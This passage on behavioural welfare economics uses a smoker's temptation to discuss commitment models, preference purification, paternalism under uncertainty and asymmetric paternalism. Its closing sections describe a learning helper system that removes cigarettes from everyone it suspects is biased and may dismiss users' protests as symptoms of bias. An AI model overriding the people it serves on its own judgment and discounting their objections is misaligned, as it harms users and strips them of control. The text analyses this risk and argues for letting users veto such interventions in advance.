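Here u ranks the options as the person would if they could commit in advance, and v measures how tempting each option is. The person chooses the option that maximises u + v. Self-control lowers their utility by the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the option they choose.

For the smoker, let u be −4 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, and let abstaining have no temptation value.

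| Temptation value of smoking | What the smoker does | Welfare with cigarettes available | Welfare without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Smokes | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | Abstains | −3 | 0 |

The second smoker never smokes, but would gain 3 an evening if the cigarettes disappeared. A learner that measured success by counting cigarettes smoked would miss this gain.

The model also implies that a tax can leave a smoker worse off. Suppose a tax costs the first smoker 2 for each evening of smoking but leaves cigarettes just as tempting. Smoking now has a u + v of −6 + 5 = −1, so the smoker abstains. But the smoker loses 5 by resisting, more than the 4 lost by giving in before the tax. In *Harmful Addiction* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that taxes on drugs reduce welfare, while prohibition may increase it. They call drug use compulsive if it differs from what the person would have chosen if commitment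 had been available. In some versions of their model, an addict periodically enters rehabilitation and uses more and more of the drug between visits.

Gul and Pesendorfer hold that the diner's preferences do not change between morning and noon. On their view, removing the hamburger clearly makes the diner better off, because there is no rival self to object. But they acknowledge that a person who always gives in to temptation behaves just like someone whose preferences do change, so behaviour cannot show whether removing the temptation is a clear gain or benefits one self at another's expense. Their standard also relies on what people choose in advance, so anyone who distrusts such choices will distrust the standard.

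### Is there a rational self to find?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject attempts to find the true preferences behind a person's mistakes by asking what that person would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. They argue that this approach pictures a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that its advocates simply assume this inner agent is rational, although nobody has explained its psychology.

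Inconsistency shows that something is odd about a person's choices, but not which choice is wrong. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Another of their examples is harder to reconcile with the long-run criterion. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even when the delivery time was the same. All these choices were made in advance, yet they depended on how the person felt when choosing. Similarly, the drivers in Schilbach's study were less likely to choose the sobriety incentive when they had more alcohol in their blood.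 A helper who wants to serve the smoker's "advance preference" may therefore find that the smoker has several, depending on how they felt when they chose.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, because price ranks those options objectively. They see no such ranking of an apple and a chocolate bar, and add that a small child who wants chocolate isn't making a mistake, even if a parent has good reason to limit it.

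*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that one can correct preferences without supposing that a rational agent exists inside the person. A person's preferences as a whole can be judged by their coherence, whatever mental process produced them. This answers the objection that the inner agent is bad psychology, but it doesn't settle which wish should count, since a smoker could become coherent by giving up either cigarettes or the wish to quit. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies a related choice between requiring that what is good for a person not vary with context and deferring to the person's own choices.

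Addiction is a better case for correction than the mug example, because many smokers themselves regard their smoking as a mistake. Their regret is also a judgement made in a particular context, but it is at least their own.

On Becker and Murphy's view, the addict's choice stands because it already takes everything into account. A more modest reason to let it stand is that other people may choose even worse. Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, cites the economist Edward Glaeser's argument that lawmakers have the same biases as everyone else and less incentive to get another person's decision right. So anyone who proposes to overrule the addict has to show that they would do better, even if the addict chooses badly.

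### Acting before the question is settled

A helper may have to act without knowing which account of the smoker is true. Consider an evening when the smoker would otherwise smoke. Removing the cigarettes costs a consistent planner 1 and, by the long-run criterion, gains a present-biased smoker 4. If p is the chance that the smoker is biased, removal pays on average when

4p > 1 × (1 − p), that is, when p > 20%

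A helper could therefore take cigarettes from someone who is probably a contented smoker. That conclusion depends on comparing a loss of 1 under one hypothesis with a gain of 4 under the other, and the smoker's record does not justify that comparison. The same record fits a planner who chooses more noisily and values smoking at 4.4. Removing the cigarettes would then be worthwhile only if p exceeded 4.4/8.4, or about 52%.

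The difficulty is like comparing how much two people enjoy a meal, although both hypotheses concern the same person. The example avoids it by assuming that an evening's smoking brings a pleasure of 6 under either hypothesis. Money could provide a rough common unit, since the smoker's income is the same under both. Another method is to rescale each hypothesis so that its best and worst outcomes are equally far apart. The planner's 1 and the biased smoker's 4 then count equally, and the threshold becomes 50%. None of these methods follows from the data, so the designers have to choose one.

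The helper may be unsure about values as well as facts. Suppose it thinks the long-run criterion is right with probability q, and otherwise accepts the smoker's judgement in the moment, under which removal leaves even a biased smoker worse off by 1. Removal is then worthwhile only if p × q exceeds 20%. If the helper is 60% sure that the smoker is biased but only 30% sure that advance preferences should count, p × q is 18%, and it should leave the cigarettes alone. People may also resent interference. If being overruled makes any smoker worse off by a further 1, removal leaves a planner worse off by 2 and a biased smoker better off by 3, which raises the original threshold from 20% to 40%.

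### Options that cost a consistent planner little

In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer and colleagues (2003) argue for "asymmetric paternalism", meaning measures that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to fully rational people. One example is a cooling-off period, during which a buyer can cancel a purchase. The table compares some options for the smoker, assuming that the nuisance of planning ahead or waiting counts as a loss of 0.1.

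| What the helper does | Consistent planner | Present-biased smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the cigarettes | Loses 1 | Gains 4 |
| Has the smoker decide the evening before | Loses 0.1 | Gains about 3.9 |
| Makes the smoker wait for each cigarette | Loses 0.1 | Gains if the wait is long enough that the pleasure no longer counts as immediate |
| Offers a free lock | Loses nothing by declining | Gains 4 if sophisticated, little if naive |

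Having the smoker decide the evening before is worthwhile if the chance of bias is above 2.5%. At a 50% chance, it gains 1.9 on average, compared with 1.5 for removing the cigarettes. Deciding the evening before also helps naive smokers. In *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, O'Donoghue and Rabin propose a similar approach for whole populations, using "sin licences" that lead people to choose their future consumption in advance. They find that this can work better than a simple tax.

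Simply asking whether the smoker wants tomorrow's cigarette costs even less than a binding decision, and may reveal which account is true.

These measures do little harm to people whose earlier and later judgements agree. They do more harm to someone whose plans change for good reason, such as a smoker who declines tomorrow's cigarettes and then receives terrible news. They also favour the advance judgement whenever the two conflict. The overcautious smoker described earlier, who exaggerates the harm of smoking when planning ahead, would give up something worth 1 every evening. Offering a lock is milder because the smoker can refuse it, but anyone who accepts is still using one judgement to bind another.

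### When a learner overrides the people it classes as biased

A rule that helps on average can harm most of the people it affects. Suppose a system serves a million smokers and has an accurate estimate that 25% are present-biased, but cannot identify which ones. Since 25% is above the 20% threshold, it removes everyone's cigarettes. Each evening, the biased smokers gain a million units in total and the planners lose 750,000. The net gain is 250,000 units, but three-quarters of the users are worse off.

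A system could easily overestimate how many people are biased. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that economists sometimes blame present bias for behaviour with other causes, such as habit or wrong predictions about future tastes. They think differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to reflect tastes, prices and peer pressure in youth than differences in present bias. Monthly data can also mislead. If a month's purchases combine thirty daily decisions, each slightly biased, a model that treats the month as one decision will produce a very high estimate of impatience.

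Once the system has removed the cigarettes, it may not discover its error, because it no longer sees the smoker choose. A protest that evening is weak evidence, since a planner and a present-biased smoker would both want a cigarette then. A system already confident that the smoker is biased could dismiss every such complaint as a symptom of the bias.

An objection made in the morning about the coming evening is much more informative. As with the choice of tomorrow's cigarette, about 90% of consistent planners would ask to keep the cigarettes, compared with only about 1% of present-biased smokers. A single request would therefore reduce the odds that the person is present-biased by a factor of about 90. A system that lets people veto its interventions in advance, and learns from the vetoes, can find many of the planners it has misclassified.
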